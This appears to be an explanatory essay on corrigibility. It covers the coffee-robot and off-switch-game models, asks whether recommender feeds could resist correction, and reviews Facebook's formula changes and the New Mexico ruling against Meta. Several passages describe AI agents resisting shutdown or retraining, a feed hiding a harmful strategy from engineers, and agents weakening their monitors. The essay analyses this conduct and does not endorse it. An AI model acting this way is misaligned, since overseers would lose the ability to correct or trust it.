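The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so keeping people away from the switch helps it get the coffee. The same reasoning applies to a change of goal. If engineers plan to reprogram the robot to fetch tea, it will evaluate that plan by its current goal, and the plan would result in less coffee.

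In *Corrigibility* (2015), which named the problem, Nate Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have an incentive to resist. They looked for a way to design an agent that would neither stop people from pressing its shutdown button nor try to get them to press it. The agent also had to keep the button working and build the same arrangement into any new systems it created.

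One idea they examined is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Suppose a personal agent expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and 4 if its user presses the button. It would give up as much as 6 points to prevent the press. The designers can remove this incentive by adding a bonus when the button is pressed:

value if pressed = 4 + (10 − 4) = 10

The agent is now indifferent between the two. With a bonus of 7, it would have tried to get the button pressed. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire comes loose, the agent won't give up even a tenth of a point to repair it, and any helper programs it writes may have no button. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.

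### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that is trying to do what a particular human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether it should go ahead. They show that, given this uncertainty, waiting has a positive value for the robot if the human is at least somewhat rational.

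Suppose a personal agent has drafted a blunt reply to the parking complaint. Sending it is worth 10 points if the user wants it sent, and −10 if it would start a feud the user would regret. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent is 60% confident that the user wants the reply sent, sending it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. A user who never makes mistakes would approve the good replies and stop the bad ones, so asking such a user is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The last column of the table is for a user who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

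| Agent's confidence in the reply | Send without asking | Ask a user who is never wrong | Ask a user who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs, an agent that is probably right does better by asking whenever the user is less likely than the agent to be wrong. At 60% confidence, it should ask even the fallible user, but at 90% it should send the reply without asking. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the agent learns what its user wants, and disappears if the agent becomes certain, even if it is wrong.

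Whether an agent should ask before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as how confident the agent is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the value of acting as a random quantity that the human knows and the robot doesn't, which also lets us study cases where a mistake is rare but terrible. Suppose 99 replies in 100 gain the user 1 point and the other loses 1,000. An agent that sends them all without asking loses about 9 points per reply on average, despite being 99% confident in each. Asking a user who is wrong 5% of the time gains about 0.4 points per reply. If the user is wrong 20% of the time, even asking loses points, and the agent does best to switch itself off.

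An engagement-maximising system doesn't have this kind of uncertainty. Its predictions of whether a user will comment may be uncertain, but its formula scores a comment as 10 points rather than treating it as evidence of what someone wants. If designers gave a capable agent such a formula as its fixed goal, the agent would be in the coffee robot's position, because a user reaching for the off switch would threaten its score without giving it any information about what to aim for.

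### What a feed would need before it could resist

The two-post feed scores the parking complaint at 1.10 whether or not engineers plan to replace the feed tomorrow. A short-horizon feed has no incentive to resist correction, because its score doesn't include anything that correction could take away.

A long-horizon feed could have an incentive to avoid correction. In the two-visit example, starting with disputes yielded 20.5 minutes and starting with broad content yielded 20. Suppose disputes lead some users to complain, creating a 10% chance that engineers shut the feed down before the second visit. Starting with disputes is now worth 8 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 19.25 minutes, which is less than the 20 from broad content. Any chance of shutdown above 4% makes broad content the better start. But if some users never complain, the best plan is to show disputes only to them. The engineers would then receive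 no complaints and have no reason to look for a problem, so the feed would evade oversight without representing it.

To learn this plan, though, the system would need training data in which shutdowns cut off its reward. The logs of a real feed are unlikely to contain such data, because when engineers replace one version with another, the same users keep scrolling and the platform keeps recording their time. So a long horizon alone is probably not enough to make a feed avoid correction.

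The ability to plan would let a system work out what it would lose in a shutdown without having been through one. Memory would let it keep track of who had objected and carry on with a plan for days. It would also need some means of interfering, which a feed lacks because it can only choose and order posts. A personal agent with access to email, files and code could delete a log or change a setting. Agents built on language models can have all of these features, and in 2026 AI companies reported several cases of such agents weakening or getting around the systems meant to monitor them. Building a recommender from the same kind of network doesn't by itself add these features. OneRec's generator, for example, works much like a chatbot but can only recommend videos.

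### When companies reweight their own systems

Facebook meant its 2018 formula to be a correction. The company wanted "meaningful social interactions" to replace passive viewing, and it was prepared to lose some engagement. Zuckerberg said early that year that showing fewer viral videos had already cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

Facebook had introduced a measure called meaningful social interactions to correct its feed. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* described what followed, using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. The formula gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier to suit it. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that seemed likely to be reshared along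 long chains of people. Facebook did so for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

*The Washington Post* reported a related case from the same documents. Starting in 2017, Facebook counted an "angry" reaction as worth five likes. It lowered the weight in stages, to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. Leaked documents are a selection and may make a company look worse than a full record would, but these show that the algorithm did not cause the three-year delay, since anyone with access could have changed the weight in minutes.

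OpenAI corrected its over-flattering GPT-4o update much faster. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Some testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted its test results. The withdrawal was quick partly because the previous version was still available and anyone could see the fault in an ordinary conversation. A feed that gradually sets neighbours against each other would not produce such obvious examples.

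In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The protests were enough to bring it back, without any planning by the model. A system that people become attached to may be hard to withdraw even if it has no goal.

### Changing the ranking without the company

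Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, showed that outsiders can re-rank a feed without the platform's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and for ten days the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. Users whose feeds had them moved down felt warmer towards the other party, and those whose feeds had them moved up felt colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in the United States as a whole.

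Two points is a small effect, and a ten-day study can't show whether it would last. But the experiment randomly assigned people to different rankings, so it is good evidence that ranking affects these feelings, even when no posts are deleted. The method works in a web browser, but most people use phone apps, where a platform can block such tools.

Turning personalisation off may do less. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on polarisation. Chronological order changes many things at once. In that study, it reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased content from untrustworthy sources.

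The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X points to another obstacle, because switching the algorithm off had no effect comparable to switching it on. If this is because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, a regulator who orders a platform to offer a chronological feed will correct the formula but leave its earlier effects in place. The company could address some of these effects by showing users which accounts they found through recommendations and asking which they want to keep. It would also have to decide what to do with the logs it collected under the old ranking.

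### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won in two stages. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard evidence without a jury on whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that belong to everyone. On 6 August he ruled that they were (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

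The judge found that Meta had knowingly designed the platforms to maximise engagement, in ways that harmed teenagers. Much of the evidence came from the company itself. In one internal presentation, arrows led from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. According to another, from 2023, ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". In a 2019 test, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to adults it classed as groomers belonged to teenagers. Narayanan testified that the developers set the algorithm's goals and could have chosen others, for instance by asking users more often what they valued or by measuring value over longer periods.

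The finding that Meta's platforms contributed substantially to a mental health crisis is more open to dispute. One of the state's experts estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they wouldn't have had without social media. The expert drew on medical research and a 2023 survey, adjusting for other factors that the survey recorded. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole, including what doctors and teachers had seen. But a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms. In a national survey cited in the judgment, 73% of teenagers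 used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram.

To decide what he could order, Biedscheid used a comparison that Meta had proposed. If a factory pollutes the air, a court can make it stop polluting and clean up, but shouldn't demolish it. The platforms were the factory, posts and advertisements were its product, and the harm to children was the pollution.

Meta must pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, on top of the jury's penalty. The fund allots $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening and assessment, and the rest to prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies share the blame.

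The orders to stop the pollution also last five years. The table shows how they treat the main features the state complained about.

| Feature | Order for users under 18 in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or during school hours in term time, with exceptions such as messages from connections |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time spent | No more than 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
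| Recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected to | Banned |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No order |
| How the algorithm selects and ranks posts | No order |

Meta must also look harder for users under 13, stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with minors, and regularly show young people screens about the risks. New users under 18 will learn about "rabbit holes" and how to reset their recommendations. University boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers may use its data library.

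The time limit is fairly loose, at about three hours a day, but it would bind the heaviest users, since the top 1% of the state's teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there. If Meta kept choosing between versions of its feed by total time spent, it could gain nothing more from teenagers who had reached the limit, so its tests would favour versions that held lighter users for longer, even if nobody had planned this response to the order.

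### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

Biedscheid accepted that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make the platforms addictive or hard to stop using. He gave three main reasons for leaving them in place. The state's requests about the algorithm were "vague and aspirational", and granting them would have been like putting the factory into receivership. The requests would also have changed how Meta displays other people's posts, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. And because only Meta was in court, restricting features that the whole industry uses could have damaged Meta's business while teenagers moved to its competitors. He said such rules had to come from legislators or the executive.

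The objection about vagueness is fair, because an instruction to optimise for well-being doesn't specify what engineers should measure or how a judge could tell whether they had complied. But it doesn't apply to every order about ranking. A court could check whether Meta had set the comment weight to zero for minors, or had given them a chronological feed by default.

The legal objection is harder to assess. Biedscheid held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from liability, because the state was suing over the platforms' design and not over what users had posted. He found that the recommendation system, a central part of that design, was causing harm, but held that Section 230 would probably prevent him from ordering Meta to change it. He was more cautious about the First Amendment than Judge Davila, who had ruled in the California case a day earlier that personalised feeds express no message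 of the platform's own. If higher courts agree with Davila, the First Amendment will be a much smaller obstacle to regulating the algorithm, but Section 230 and the problem of singling out one company will remain.

His refusal wasn't quite complete either. The ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults directly restricts what a recommender may produce, and he considered such recommendations the most significant source of sexual exploitation on the platforms. Like a platform's content rules, the ban removes some candidates without changing how the rest are ranked. In the two-post feed, an order like this could stop the system from recommending a child's account to the man complaining about parking, or from sending a midnight notification about his complaint, but the comment weight would still be 10.

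Biedscheid also refused to appoint a monitor, saying the state hadn't specified what standards the monitor would apply. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year, though the judge may appoint a monitor later if disputes keep arising. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, welcomed the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

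### Appeals, other trials and settlements

Meta said it would appeal. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if the company posts a bond. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the company also has no deadline for introducing the safety measures.

Individual users have also sued. In March a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In June the judge refused a new trial and rejected Meta and Google's Section 230 defence (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). By July Meta was appealing (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta settled a second Los Angeles case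 during jury selection at the end of October, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

More than 3,000 similar lawsuits are in the federal courts. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit rejected the companies' attempt to stop them, as Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported. The court held only that the companies had appealed too early, and didn't decide whether Section 230 protects addictive design. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that they must now wait to appeal until the lower-court case ends.

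In the largest case, Meta agreed in late August to settle the claims of most US states, in the middle of a trial in Oakland. Reports of the amount range from "up to $16.8 billion" (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*) to as much as $17.1 billion (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). Meta also promised what Ruwitch calls "sweeping changes" to Instagram and Facebook (2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers must approve the settlement (OPB, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

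A settlement can go further than a judgment, because a company may agree to changes that a court would hesitate to impose. But product changes can be superficial. The states had accused the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting a feature called "Take a Break", which encouraged young people to close the app, although very few teenagers used it. A feature like this leaves the ranking unchanged and relies on the user to resist it.

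### Europe's rules on addictive design

European regulators have the kind of legislation that Biedscheid said he lacked. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess their risks every year, including those from the design of their recommender systems, and reduce the risks they identify. The rules cover all of these platforms, so no company can object that it alone is affected.

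The European Commission used these powers in February 2026, when it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had opened the investigation two years earlier, and an A/B-tested feed can change many times in that period.

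Correction was much quicker with a smaller product. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded users with points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case within weeks, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The rewards were new, separate from the main app and easy to remove, whereas removing the recommender would make TikTok a different product.

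The same Act also requires large platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that isn't based on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court held that Meta had made this option too hard to use, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised feed. The court ordered Meta to make the user's choice permanent. The order was much narrower than a demand for a healthier algorithm, but it dealt directly with ranking, and anyone with a phone could check whether Meta had obeyed. Many people won't switch feeds, however, and the order doesn't help them.

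### Obstacles that need a goal and obstacles that don't

We can tell the two kinds of resistance apart by imagining that the clerk with the pencil never refuses and uses any weights the company supplies. Facebook's managers would still have refused to give up meaningful social interactions, and Biedscheid would still have worried about speech law and about teenagers moving to TikTok. The obstacles in these cases came from companies, markets and law. For a short-horizon feed, there is no evidence of any other kind of resistance.

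A trained model adds a difficulty that the clerk wouldn't. After engineers cut the comment weight, the model's predictions may still reflect the year of quarrels it was trained on, and the feed may keep favouring quarrels in ways nobody expected. This makes the correction less predictable, but the system isn't working against it. New data and further training should help, whereas an agent protecting its goal might behave well during retraining and return to its old behaviour later.

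The difference also affects what a court order can achieve. Meta can hide like counts by changing a setting, and the setting will stay as the company leaves it. The order to prevent romantic conversations between chatbots and minors is harder to carry out, because it requires a particular result from a system whose behaviour comes from training. Meta could make an honest effort and still fail, since users will try wordings that its engineers never tested. If the chatbot also planned ahead and had its own reasons to keep the conversation going, the engineers would have to consider whether it behaved differently during tests. A fine would give the company a reason to try harder, but wouldn't help its engineers work out how to prevent the conversations.
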